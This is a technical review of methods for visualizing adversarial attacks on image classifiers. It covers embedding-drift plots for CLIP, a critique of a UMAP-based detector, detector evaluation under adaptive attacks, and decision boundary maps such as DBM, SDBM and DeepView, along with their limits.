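The two dimensions of a position plot mostly show differences between clean images. An alternative is to subtract each image's original embedding and plot only the change. In the earlier three-axis example, PCA fitted on the clean embeddings hid an attack that moved every embedding along the third axis. Suppose PCA is instead fitted on the changes, half from the attack and half from faint noise that barely moves the embeddings. The third axis then becomes the first component because it has almost all the variance.

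However, the plot no longer shows where each image started. A change of length 2 straight towards the boundary flips the label of an image with a margin of 1 but not of an image with a margin of 3, yet both changes appear at the same point in the plot.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (*Beyond False Stability*, 2026) made such plots for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of short class descriptions, so the image embedding plays the same role as the penultimate layer of an ordinary classifier. They recorded how the embedding shifted when they attacked an image with PGD and when they added random noise to a clean or attacked image. They then fitted one PCA to all these shifts.

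The attack vectors form a group far to the right of the origin, which means that PGD moves many different images in a broadly similar direction. Weak noise on clean images leaves the points near the centre. Strong noise, with values up to 48/255, moves both clean and attacked images to the left, and the two groups overlap. Malik and colleagues think strong noise drives the attacked embeddings out of a fragile region and back towards the clean ones.

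The overlap alone does not establish that. If noise shifts a clean embedding $h$ and its perturbed version $h'$ by the same vector $v$, then

$$(h' + v) - (h + v) = h' - h$$

and the two are as far apart as before. Better evidence comes from measurements without projection. As the noise grew, the distance between the attacked embeddings and the clean ones fell steadily towards the value for clean images with the same noise. Accuracy points the same way. Across eight datasets of fine-grained classes, PGD with a budget of 4/255 cut accuracy from 76.1% to 0.01%, and adding strong uniform noise to every image brought it back to 60.5%.

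Malik and colleagues also measured how far noise moves each embedding, which they call drift:

$$\tau(x) = \| F(x) - F(T(x)) \|$$

where $F$ computes the embedding and $T$ adds the noise. Under weak noise, attacked images drift slightly less than clean ones, a pattern known as false stability. As the noise grows the two curves cross, and under strong noise attacked images drift much more. The crossing also appeared with Gaussian noise, with changes of colour and geometry, and with attack budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. In two CLIP models that had undergone adversarial training it largely disappeared.

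A drift threshold can be used to detect attacked images. The threshold that Malik and colleagues chose wrongly flagged about one clean image in ten. They used this threshold to decide which images should receive an existing defence. For a defence that had relied on false stability, this raised accuracy on clean images from 61.7% to 73.2% and left accuracy on attacked images almost unchanged, at 69.6%.

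Other attacks may not move embeddings the same way. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) describes a simple detector based on how far an image's embedding is from where attacks are expected to move it. The detector performed reasonably, but it depends on all attacks producing similar shifts and does not use CLIP's knowledge of language.

### Perfect detection from UMAP coordinates

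Koroma, Narteni and colleagues (2025) report a far stronger result in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection Filtering and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, where a single if-then rule on one UMAP coordinate separates clean from attacked images without error. They attacked the 10,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, reduced the clean and attacked images to between 2 and 10 UMAP coordinates, and trained a decision tree to tell the two apart. Half the data was clean and half attacked, and they used 70% of it for training and 30% for testing.

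Each cell gives the percentage of clean images that the tree flagged, then the percentage of attacked images that it missed.

| UMAP coordinates | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, CW | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 / 3 | 85 / 3 | 7 / 1 | 29 / 44 |
| 3 | 2 / 3 | 50 / 16 | 0 / 0 | 45 / 33 |
| 5 | – | 20 / 7 | – | 1 / 2 |
| 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | – | 0 / 0 |

On MNIST with ten coordinates, the rule for CW is a single test, which counts an image as attacked if its last coordinate exceeds 5.113. Ten-fold cross-validation and a further attack, DeepFool, gave similar figures. DeepFool steps towards the nearest boundary of a linear approximation of the classifier.

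These numbers are hard to reconcile with the results above, and the procedure probably explains why. Koroma and colleagues ran UMAP separately on the clean and attacked images, then combined the coordinates in one file. This seems to mean that they fitted UMAP anew each time. If so, the two layouts share no coordinate system, and a tree can learn which layout a row comes from without learning anything about attacks. They also noticed that the layout had flipped when they compared a plot of all 70,000 MNIST images with one of the test images alone. With more coordinates, two unrelated layouts are more likely to differ clearly along at least one axis, which would explain why the errors disappear with ten.

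Two of their other results support this suspicion. CW fooled their MNIST network on only 2.4% of the images, so a rule with no errors also had to flag the 97.6% that did not fool it, however little the attack had changed them. And when they replaced UMAP with PCA on CIFAR-10, the tree with ten coordinates caught 13% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 15% of the clean ones, which is no better than guessing. PCA has no random layout, and it produces nearly identical axes for two nearly identical sets of images. The comparison, which Koroma and colleagues took as proof of UMAP's superiority, is at least as good a sign that the separation came from UMAP's layouts.

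Splitting the rows into 70% and 30% does not help, because both parts come from the same two layouts. To classify a new image, someone would first have to choose which layout to place it in, which is the decision the detector is supposed to make. An easy control would be to run UMAP separately on two random halves of the clean images and train the tree to classify which half each image came from. If the tree succeeds, the coordinates alone are enough to identify the UMAP run.

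Koroma and colleagues also applied UMAP to raw pixel values instead of the classifier's embeddings, so even a sound version of their experiment would reveal little about the hidden layers. On CIFAR-10, their clean classes overlap heavily in the projection. In *Projecting the Pattern of Adversarial Attack in Low Dimensional Space*, Tan, Goh and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of input directly, on three datasets and three attacks, and got encouraging results when they extracted features with a convolutional network before applying UMAP.

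### Attackers who know the detector

Even if a properly fitted projection showed perturbed images as a separate group, this would not make a reliable detector, as Carlini and Wagner (2017) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. A safe detector must flag every image within the attacker's budget that the classifier gets wrong. A test against a known attack counts only how many of the misclassified images found by that attack the detector flags. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the detector, searches for misclassified images that the detector misses, and a plot of the known attack contains none of these.

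Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, and adaptive attacks defeated all of them. Several failed even when the attacker did not know about the detector. One detector was a second neural network that takes the hidden layers of the first as input. It caught 99% of images from simple attacks, but the best version they could train for the CW attack caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images. It failed completely against an adaptive attack. The average perturbation needed on CIFAR-10 rose from an $L_2$ length of 0.169 to 0.227, which is still too small to see.

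Another detector works much like looking for outliers in an embedding plot. It averages how near an image's embedding at the last hidden layer lies to the training embeddings of the predicted class, and flags images with a low score. On CIFAR-10, the perturbed image scored higher than the original 80% of the time, although the attack was not designed to evade the detector. By this measure, perturbed images usually fitted their new class better than the originals fitted theirs. On MNIST, the detector worked against attackers who were unaware of it. Adaptive attacks also evaded it there, but the average perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice.

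Results on MNIST can be misleading about whether perturbed images form a separate group. One of the ten detectors used PCA on the pixels, where perturbed digits put more weight on the last components than clean digits do. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly black in MNIST and slightly brighter after an attack. They did not find the difference on CIFAR-10.

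A plot can still be a valid description of the attack that produced it. For example, if PGD images form a group at some layer, the grouping is a property of PGD and that network.

Yun and Masukawa study their detector under adaptive attacks, and *USAD* (2026) tests a statistical detector on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against an attacker with full access to the classifier and the detector. Malik and colleagues instead assume an attacker who does not know about the defence, arguing that real attackers would work from the public model. They therefore have not tested their drift threshold against an attacker who tries to evade it.

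In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) built a detector that reads four intermediate stages of a classifier. Their main aim was to transfer a trained detector to a different classifier. Every attack in the final evaluation was designed to fool the classifier and the detector together, within a budget of 8/255, on CIFAR-10, house numbers and a third collection of photographs. The attacks cut the classifiers' average accuracy from 85% to 9%. The average ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random attacked image a higher score than a random clean one, was 0.88 for the detector adapted to the new classifier and 0.84 for one trained on it from scratch. At a fixed threshold, the two were right about 71% and 67% of the time, so some signal survived, but far too little to rely on. A detector transferred without adaptation scored 0.30, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, which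 suggests that what it had learned was tied to the first network's representation.

Even the 0.88 may overstate how well the detector works. The adapted detector scored 0.84 against the single-step FGSM attack and between 0.87 and 0.91 against the three iterative attacks. An iterative attack can always use the single-step image, so a well-designed one should be no easier to detect unless it causes many more misclassifications. Carlini and Wagner had warned that the most obvious way of attacking a detector often makes it look much more robust than it is.

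## Colouring the plane with the classifier's answers

A scatter plot leaves the space between its points blank, so the reader has to guess where the boundaries between classes lie. Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues (2019), in *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps*, regard this as the key limitation of scatter plots for studying boundaries. A decision map fills the space by constructing an image for every position in the plane and colouring that position according to the class the classifier gives the image.

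### From a position back to an image

The construction starts from a trained classifier $f$ and has five steps:

1. Project a set of images onto the plane with a projection $P$.
2. Fit an inverse projection, which maps positions in the plane back to images, using the images and their positions as examples.
3. Lay a regular grid over the plane.
4. Compute an image for each grid position with the inverse projection.
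5. Classify these images and colour the grid positions accordingly.

In symbols, the colour at position $u$ is

$$\text{colour}(u) = f\big(P^{-1}(u)\big)$$

Many different images can share a position in the plane, and the inverse projection returns only one of them, so $P^{-1}$ is not a true inverse despite the notation. A decision map therefore samples the boundary only along a single surface in image space. The same method would work for embeddings, with the final layer as the classifier, but in all the maps below the inverse projection returns images.

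A grid of 300 by 300 positions requires 90,000 classifications, and doubling the width and height quadruples that number. This is too slow for interactive use, so Wang, Grosu and Telea developed faster techniques in *Computing fast and accurate maps for explaining classification models*.

The decision boundary map (DBM) method of Rodrigues and colleagues accepts any projection. Early versions used the inverse projection iLAMP, which averages the original images and gives more weight to those whose points lie close by. *UnProjection* (Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues, 2021) describes its replacement, NNInv, a neural network that takes the two coordinates of a point, passes them through four hidden layers and outputs a full set of pixel values. Training minimises the difference between these values and those of the original image.

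The best version of NNInv reconstructed MNIST digits with an average error of 0.062 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about 16 of the 255 brightness steps, while the common attack budget on CIFAR-10 allows a change of at most 8. An inverse projection with errors this large is unlikely to reproduce an adversarial perturbation. The colour beneath a perturbed image's point is the classifier's answer for a rough reconstruction, which may differ from its answer for the perturbed image itself.

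### Maps that show the projection's errors

Rodrigues and colleagues compared 28 projection methods on four kinds of classifier, each trained to distinguish T-shirts from ankle boots in Fashion-MNIST. A flat boundary can separate these two classes, and all four classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, so a good map should have two solid areas with a nearly straight line between them. Rodrigues and colleagues judged t-SNE and UMAP to be among the five best methods. Several other methods produced ragged or broken areas for the same classifiers.

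They then mapped all ten classes with the five best methods. The maps of the four classifiers looked much alike under any one projection, but maps of the same classifier differed visibly from one projection to another. Much of what a reader sees in a decision map therefore comes from the projection.

The ten-class maps also contained many islands, small patches of one colour inside another. Rodrigues and colleagues give three possible causes. The projection may have placed an image among others it does not resemble, the classifier may have made an error, or similar images may really belong to different classes. Marking the misclassified images on the map helps identify the errors, but an island with no misclassified images could still have either of the other two causes.

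*SDBM* (Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues, 2022) attributes some of this noise to fitting the projection and its inverse separately, since an image mapped to the plane and back may then look quite different. Its method, supervised decision boundary maps, trains one neural network for both and uses the class labels to bring points of the same class closer together. In the paper's speed test, SDBM drew a map of 500-dimensional data in about 7 seconds, compared with 5 minutes for DBM with UMAP and iLAMP.

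The SDBM maps are also much smoother. Logistic regression has flat decision boundaries in image space, so the noisy patchwork that DBM drew for it on the ten Fashion-MNIST classes cannot be right. The SDBM map is closer to what one would expect. But smoothness is weak evidence of accuracy when the projection has used the labels to separate the classes. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal way to assess a map whose true boundaries are unknown.

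Map accuracy, the share of images whose points lie on the colour of their predicted class, is a partial check. *ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) measured it for DBM with t-SNE and NNInv, and also tried projecting Shapley values instead of pixel values. A pixel's Shapley value measures how much it contributes to the classifier's output, so images that the classifier treats alike should end up close together.

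| Images | Classifier's accuracy | Map accuracy, pixel values | Map accuracy, Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| House numbers | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| Four classes of CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

The house-number classifier was right 95% of the time, but its ordinary map was split into tiny fragments and misrepresented three-quarters of its answers. A reader could easily conclude from the map that the classifier was erratic.

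The Shapley map placed light, grey and dark 3s in separate areas, and split the 7s similarly. Watkin and colleagues then reduced the images of these two digits to their edges, which removes the difference in brightness, and retrained the network. Its accuracy rose by 1.3%.

Neither version worked well on photographs. The images NNInv returned for the four CIFAR-10 classes did not resemble the originals, and first attempts with all ten classes gave a map accuracy below 20%. According to Watkin and colleagues, DeepView is the only decision-map method anyone has applied to all of CIFAR-10.

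### Distances that include the classifier's output

Like ShapDBM, *DeepView* brings the classifier into the projection. Its authors, Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, do this by changing the distance between images. They draw a straight line from image $x$ to image $y$, divide it into $n$ equal steps at the points $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_n$, and add up two kinds of change:

$$d(x,y) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ (1-\lambda)\, d_{JS}\big(f(p_{i-1}), f(p_i)\big) + \lambda\, \| p_{i-1} - p_i \| \Big]$$

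In this formula, $f$ gives the full list of class probabilities, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The second term is the ordinary distance between images. The first is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how much the probabilities change. For two lists of probabilities $p$ and $q$ with average $m = (p+q)/2$, it is

$$d_{JS}(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{m_c} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{m_c}}$$

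Suppose there are only two classes, ship and car. Two images of ships are 0.4 apart, and the classifier gives each of them a ship probability of 0.9. Halfway between them, the ship probability drops to 0.2 and the classifier answers car. The Jensen-Shannon distance between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) is 0.525. With $\lambda = 0.65$ and two steps, each covering an image distance of 0.2, the total is

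$$2 \times (0.35 \times 0.525 + 0.65 \times 0.2) = 0.63$$

If the classifier had assigned "ship" the same probability along the whole path, only the image term would remain, and the distance would be 0.26. Comparing only the two end points would miss this difference, because the probabilities there are identical. The table adds a perturbed image to the example.

| Pair | Image distance | Ship probability at start, middle and end | DeepView distance |
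|---|---|---|---|
| Two ships, ship all the way | 0.4 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.26 |
| Two ships, car in between | 0.4 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.63 |
| A ship and its perturbed version | 0.02 | 0.9, 0.55, 0.2 | 0.20 |
| The perturbed ship and a clean car | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.26 |

The perturbation barely changes the image but changes the classifier's output a lot, so the perturbed ship is about 16 times farther from its original than it would be with the image term alone.

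Schulz and colleagues define the distance as the length of the shortest path between the two images. Using a straight line instead makes the computation feasible, but the midpoint between two photographs is both images overlaid, unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output there may be erratic. With few steps, the sum can also miss a narrow region of another class.

The share of the distance that comes from the image depends on the units of the image distance as well as on $\lambda$. Schulz and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.8 and kept 0.65, the largest that did not noticeably reduce the agreement between neighbouring points. They then passed the distances to UMAP, with 30 neighbours per point.

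Every pair of images needs its own line, so the work grows with the square of the number of images. A set of 300 has 44,850 pairs, and a set of 600 has 179,700. Computing the distances for 600 small Fashion-MNIST images took about 90 seconds on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card.

### An inverse projection made of anchors

For the way back, DeepView uses a weighted average in place of a neural network. Each projected image $i$ has a position $u_i$ in the plane and an anchor $\theta_i$, a list of numbers as long as the image. The image for a new position $u$ is

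$$P^{-1}(u) = \sum_i \frac{w_i(u)/\sigma_i}{\sum_j w_j(u)/\sigma_j}\, \theta_i, \qquad w_i(u) = \frac{1}{1 + a \| u - u_i \|^2}$$

The weights $w_i$ fall with distance in the plane at a rate set by $a$. The local scale $\sigma_i$ is the one UMAP computed for image $i$. The *DeepView* preprint explains how to find the anchors by inverting the matrix of weights, so that the average at each original image's position returns that image.

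For example, suppose two one-pixel images with values 0.3 and 0.6 are 1 apart in the plane, with $a = 1$ and equal $\sigma$. At each image's position, its own anchor has a weight of 2/3 and the other anchor has a weight of 1/3. To reproduce both images, the anchors must be 0 and 0.9, since $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.9 = 0.3$ and $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.9 = 0.6$. Halfway between the two positions, the inverse projection returns 0.45.

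This method has an advantage over NNInv for plotting attacks. If a perturbed image is among those that determine the anchors, the inverse projection can reproduce it almost exactly, including its perturbation. Away from the original positions, however, the result is a blend.

### How accurate the maps are

Schulz and colleagues tested DeepView on a 20-layer network that classified 91.7% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. They plotted 300 of these images, chosen at random. They also mapped a small Fashion-MNIST network.

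Neighbour agreement, in the table below, is the share of images for which a vote among the five nearest points in the plane matches the network's prediction. The other measure, map accuracy, was computed separately for the 70% of images used to fit the map and for the rest.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour agreement, UMAP with ordinary distances | 18.3% | 66.1% |
| Neighbour agreement, UMAP with DeepView's distances | 96.3% | 94.8% |
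| Map accuracy, images used in the fit | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| Map accuracy, held-out images | 83.3% | 95.0% |

The score rose from 18.3% to 96.3% partly because the new distance includes the network's output, and the test measures whether points with the same output lie together. At $\lambda = 0$, two images would be at distance zero whenever the output stayed constant between them, however different they looked. The choice of $\lambda$ also favoured a high score. The 96.3% shows that UMAP kept most of the class information in the distances when it reduced them to two dimensions. It does not show that the network separates the classes well, because even a badly trained network could score well.

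The 18.3% is also a weak baseline, because it comes from distances between raw pixel values. Steinberg and Munro obtained ten clear clusters on CIFAR-10 by applying UMAP to penultimate-layer embeddings. Schulz and colleagues did not compare DeepView with a plot of this kind, so their result does not show how much its distance improves on ordinary embeddings.

Map accuracy on the fitted images is close to 100%, largely because the anchors are there to reproduce those images. The held-out figure of 83.3% is the most informative in the table, because the inverse projection had to construct an image for a position it had not seen and the network had to give that image the right class. With 300 images, the figure corresponds to 75 out of 90, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 90%. It is also a poor measure of accuracy in the gaps between classes, where most of the plotted boundary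 runs, because held-out images come from the same test set as the others and few are likely to land there.

A map without the inverse projection could match the network's predictions more often. Judging by the neighbour agreement, colouring each position by a vote of its five nearest points would be right for about 96% of the images. The tests differ somewhat, but the gap suggests that reconstruction errors make DeepView's map somewhat less accurate. However, the inverse projection lets a reader look at the image behind any position and see how the network responds to it.

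Wang, Machado and Telea (2023) tested DBM, SDBM and DeepView in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* and found that no method was consistently best. They recommend DBM to users who have already chosen a projection, and advise against DeepView when speed or smooth boundaries matter.

| Method | Projection | Inverse projection | What the projection uses besides the images |
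|---|---|---|---|
| DBM | any | iLAMP or NNInv, fitted afterwards | nothing, unless the chosen projection does |
| SDBM | neural network | trained together with the projection | class labels |
| DeepView | UMAP | weighted average of anchors | the classifier's output |

### A pocket of "car" among the ships

Schulz and colleagues added one FGSM image to the 300 CIFAR-10 images to show how an attack appears on such a map. The image was of a ship, but the network classified it as a car. Its point lies on a small patch of the car colour inside the ship area.

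They then used the inverse projection to view the images at several positions around the point. Four of these images look much alike, but the network classified them as ship (100% confidence), car (66%), car (100%) and ship (99%). Schulz and colleagues describe the patch as a "pocket" of the car class whose images still look like natural ships to a person. The image at another nearby position, close to an area of the bird class, looks like a bird, but the network classified it as a ship with 100% confidence.

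These answers are real outputs of the network, so there are ship-like images on both sides of its decision boundary in image space. The size and shape of the pocket are less informative. If the perturbed image was among those used to determine the anchors, the inverse projection reproduces its perturbation at its own point, and the perturbation fades with distance from there. The label must then change back to ship somewhere, and where it changes depends partly on the setting $a$, so a pocket that is wide in the plane may not be wide in image space.

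Whether a pocket appears can depend on $\lambda$. In the worked example, the perturbed ship is 0.20 from its original and 0.26 from the clean car, so it would tend to be placed among the ships. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the lowest value that Schulz and colleagues tried, it would be 0.44 from its original and 0.08 from the clean car, so it would tend to be placed among the cars.

This helps explain why the perturbed image appears in a pocket here, while many perturbed images in the plots of embeddings land in the cluster of their new class. DeepView combines the image distance, which is small, with the change in output, which is large, and the user sets their relative weight with $\lambda$. One perturbed image can illustrate this behaviour, but measuring how often attacks produce pockets would require mapping many perturbed images at several values of $\lambda$.

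The inverse projection was more useful in a second experiment, on a backdoor. Schulz and colleagues added a small pattern to some training images of one Fashion-MNIST class and labelled them as another class. The network learned to respond to the pattern but still classified 90% of clean test images correctly. On a map of 600 test images, 20 of them with the pattern, some points classified as trousers lay unexpectedly close to the bags. The images at these positions were bags with a mark in the top right corner, which revealed both the problem and its cause. However, the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves, so they knew what to look for.

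### Maps of a network with a robust first layer

*First line of defense* uses DeepView to compare a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network with a version that differs only in its first layer. The modified layer has 256 filters of 15 by 15 pixels instead of 16 filters of 3 by 3, and adds a step that keeps only the largest value in each 5-by-5 neighbourhood. These changes are meant to smooth out the perturbation before it reaches the rest of the network.

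At a budget of 1/255, the new layer raised accuracy under PGD from 27.0% to 60.0% and under AutoAttack from 12.4% to 55.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 83.1%.

Each network's map shows the same 300 test images after an attack that the study does not name. On the original network's map, most of the images are misclassified and the coloured areas are scattered. The modified network's map has far fewer errors. *First line of defense* cites the maps as evidence that the new layer gives the decision regions better margins.

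The maps support the claim that the modified network classifies more of these images correctly, but the accuracy figures already establish this with many more images. The maps are poor evidence about margins because DeepView's distances depend partly on the network's output. An image the network misclassifies therefore tends to be placed away from its own class, with a patch of background colour around it. More errors will usually make a map more scattered, even if the decision boundary in image space is the same.

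In the study's maps of clean images, the original network's map is tidier than the modified network's, whose areas match the correct labels less well. The original network's map is orderly for clean images but scattered for perturbed ones, even though its decision boundary in image space is the same in both cases.

The choice of budget also matters. The modified network's accuracy under PGD drops to 36.8% at 2/255, 11.0% at 4/255 and 0.85% at 8/255. At 8/255, almost every point on its map would have the wrong label, and the advantage visible at 1/255 would probably disappear.

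The two maps also have different layouts, because DeepView computes its distances from each network's own output. It would help to know how much a layout changes for reasons unrelated to robustness. Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues (2023), in *Stability Analysis of Supervised Decision Boundary Maps*, found that SDBM maps remained stable under various changes to the classifier's training set. To their knowledge, nobody had tested the stability of comparable methods.

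Using the same plane for both networks would avoid the problem. The inverse projection returns ordinary images, so both networks can classify the same image at every grid position, and any difference in colour must come from the networks. Rodrigues and colleagues compared their four classifiers this way, using one fixed projection. With DeepView, one could compute the layout from the original network's output, keep it fixed, and colour it again with the modified network's answers.

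## How much of the boundary a decision map shows

A decision map shows the classifier's predictions only for the images that the inverse projection returns. Wang and Telea found that existing inverse projections send the plane to a two-dimensional surface in image space, so the lines on a map show only where this surface crosses the decision boundary.

### A surface through the space of images

Each position on the map has two coordinates, and a small change in either usually changes the returned image only slightly. The images for all positions therefore form a two-dimensional surface, which may bend and fold. An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values, so the decision boundary among images has 783 dimensions, one fewer than the space it divides. The surface and the boundary generally meet along curves, because 2 + 783 − 784 = 1. The map shows only these curves, as lines, and omits the rest of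 the boundary.

Suppose that each image has only three numbers, and that the classifier labels images inside a ball of radius 1 as birds and all others as airplanes. If the surface is a flat plane through the centre of the ball, the map shows a bird disc of radius 1. If the plane is 0.8 from the centre, the disc has a radius of 0.6. If it is 1.2 from the centre, the whole map has the airplane colour, although the nearest image on it is only 0.2 from the bird region. Each map correctly shows the classifier's labels for the images it contains.

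Wang and Telea drew such surfaces for real data, using three measurements from each of 100 iris flowers of two species. They trained six kinds of classifier, coloured a 150 by 150 by 150 grid of points by each classifier's predictions, and drew the surfaces from DBM, SDBM and DeepView inside it. The surfaces cut the true boundary roughly at right angles. The DBM and SDBM surfaces were smooth but did not pass close to all the data points. DeepView's surface was rougher and connected the data points, so its map mostly covers the space near and between known examples.

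One of the classifiers, a decision tree, assigned two separate blocks of the space to the same species. Only the DBM map showed two areas, and this result depended on the projection. Wang and Telea (2025), in *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, repeated the test with three more inverse projections and with MDS as the projection for DBM. None of the six maps showed the two pieces. The opposite error is also possible, since a surface can cut a single U-shaped region twice, so that the map shows two areas. The number of areas on a map is therefore weak evidence about the number of regions among images.

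Decision maps do better on global properties of the boundary, such as smoothness. Logistic regression, the support vector machine and the neural network had smoother boundaries than the other three classifiers, and the maps showed this. In their first study, Wang and Telea concluded that decision maps capture such properties quite well.

A crumpled surface cuts even a flat boundary along a ragged line, which is why the DeepView map of logistic regression looked complex in the later comparison. A ragged line can therefore come from the classifier or the surface. Comparing classifiers on one fixed surface, as Rodrigues and colleagues did with their four, removes this ambiguity.

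### Estimating the dimension

Nobody can draw a surface in 784 dimensions, so Wang and Telea estimated its intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which a set of points really extends. They took each point's 120 nearest neighbours and ran PCA on this small group. With the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ scaled to add up to 1, the local dimension is

$$d = \min \Big\{ m : \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i > 0.95 \Big\}$$

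If the directions account for 60%, 30%, 6% and 4% of the variance, it takes the first three to pass 95%, so $d = 3$. Averaging $d$ over all points gives the estimate for the whole set.

Wang and Telea took this measurement on 5,000 MNIST digits, then projected the digits to the plane, mapped them back to images with an inverse projection, and measured those images too. A perfect inverse projection would preserve the dimension.

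The numbers depend on the counting method. The estimate for the original digits was 53.3, well above the 13 to 33 reported in earlier studies. In the 2025 comparison, Wang and Telea instead counted the directions that each account for at least 1% of the variance and got 20.0.

| MNIST images | Directions needed to pass 95% of the variance | Directions with at least 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| Original digits | 53.3 | 20.0 |
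| Returned by DBM | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Returned by SDBM | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Returned by DeepView | 6.0 | 7.6 |

Under both rules, projecting the digits to the plane and mapping them back removes most of their variation. More complex data did not produce more complex results. For artificial clusters that spread equally in 100 dimensions, the first study estimated 66 dimensions for the data, which is too low, but only 2.0 for the points from DBM and SDBM and 3.7 for those from DeepView.

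These figures describe the positions of projected data points. For the maps themselves, Wang and Telea inverted a 500 by 500 grid of positions. The estimate was 2 almost everywhere for DBM and SDBM, and it averaged 2.2 for DeepView across five datasets. DeepView reached higher values near the data points, up to 9 on recordings from phone motion sensors. When Wang and Telea examined two such areas on a finer grid, the estimate fell close to 2. DeepView's surface bends so sharply there that 120 neighbours on a coarse grid spread over several folds, which raises the estimate.

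Wang and Telea point out that a continuous map from the plane could in principle fill more than two dimensions, since space-filling curves, known since 1890, map a line continuously onto a whole square. A neural network such as NNInv cannot do this, because it stretches any distance by at most a fixed factor, and such a map never raises the dimension. The result that NNInv produces only surfaces was therefore certain on an infinitely fine grid. The measurements also show that these surfaces are close to flat at the scale of a map's pixels.

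Adding a few coordinates would not solve the problem either. In the 2025 comparison, Wang and Telea tested DBM and SDBM with 2 to 25 coordinates. The reconstruction error fell as coordinates were added, but the dimension of the returned data stopped rising at around 5 coordinates for SDBM and 10 to 20 for DBM, and did not always reach the dimension of the original data.

### A position far from any line can be close to the boundary

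A reader may assume that a point in the middle of a large coloured area is safe from small perturbations. In *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps*, Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2024) tested this on a neural network that classifies MNIST digits, using a map built with t-SNE and NNInv. The network's confidence was close to 100% almost everywhere, except in narrow bands along the lines between areas.

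For each pixel $u$ of the map, they estimated the smallest change to its image that alters the label:

$$D(u) = \min_{\delta} \Big\{ \|\delta\|_2 \;:\; f\big(P^{-1}(u) + \delta\big) \ne f\big(P^{-1}(u)\big) \Big\}$$

This is the margin among images, measured in all 784 dimensions. Finding the exact minimum is too hard, so Machado and colleagues used the DeepFool attack. For predicted class $i$ and another class $j$, the attack's linear approximation near the image $x$ puts their tie at a distance of

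$$\frac{z_i(x) - z_j(x)}{\| \nabla_x z_i(x) - \nabla_x z_j(x) \|_2}$$

It steps towards the class with the smallest such distance and repeats the calculation until the label changes. Machado and colleagues ran it on thousands of images at once, which let them fill a 300-by-300-pixel map in less than a second on an ordinary computer.

The distances varied in complex ways within each coloured area and did not follow the distance to the nearest line on the map. Some entire areas were brittle, meaning that a small change to any image in them altered its label, even though the network was highly confident there.

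The formula shows how high confidence and a small margin can occur together. With two classes, confidence depends only on the numerator, which is the predicted class's lead in score. A lead of 10 gives a confidence of 99.995%. If that lead shrinks by 5 for each unit of $L_2$ distance, the boundary is 2 units away, but if it shrinks by 100 per unit, the boundary is only 0.1 units away.

DeepFool can miss the shortest route to the boundary, so each distance it finds is an upper limit. A low value therefore proves that a position is brittle, but a position with a high value may be brittle too. Machado and colleagues also rescaled the distances to run from 0 to 1 before colouring the map, so it only ranks positions. Users have to look up the exact values in the researchers' software to see which positions an attack with a given budget could reach.

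A brittle position matters less if its image looks nothing like a real digit. Machado and colleagues therefore added a second view that colours each position by the distance from its image to the nearest training image. The images in the area for the digit 1 stayed close to the training images, even where the map had no data points. At the border between the areas for 2 and 6, the images were far from any training image of the class the network assigned them. That border shows how the network extrapolates and may have little to do with real digits.

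A line on the map still gives some information about the margin. If position $v$ lies across a line from position $u$, changing the image at $u$ into the image at $v$ is one way of changing the label, so

$$D(u) \le \| P^{-1}(v) - P^{-1}(u) \|_2$$

A map can therefore prove that an image is close to the boundary, but not that it is far away. Suppose that images have three pixels, that the inverse projection sends position $(a, b)$ to the image $(a, b, 0.5)$, and that the classifier labels an image bird if its third pixel exceeds 0.52 and airplane otherwise. Every position on the map is then labeled airplane, even though every image on it is only 0.02 from the boundary.

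### Where the map stretches

To use the inequality, a reader needs to know how much the image changes between $u$ and $v$, and the same gap on the map can stand for very different changes. Machado and colleagues measure this with the Jacobian of the inverse projection, a matrix $J$ that gives the rate at which each of the $n$ pixel values changes with each of the two map coordinates. Their expansion measure is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

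$$E(u) = \| J(u) \|_F = \sqrt{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{2} \left( \frac{\partial P^{-1}_i}{\partial u_k} \right)^2 }$$

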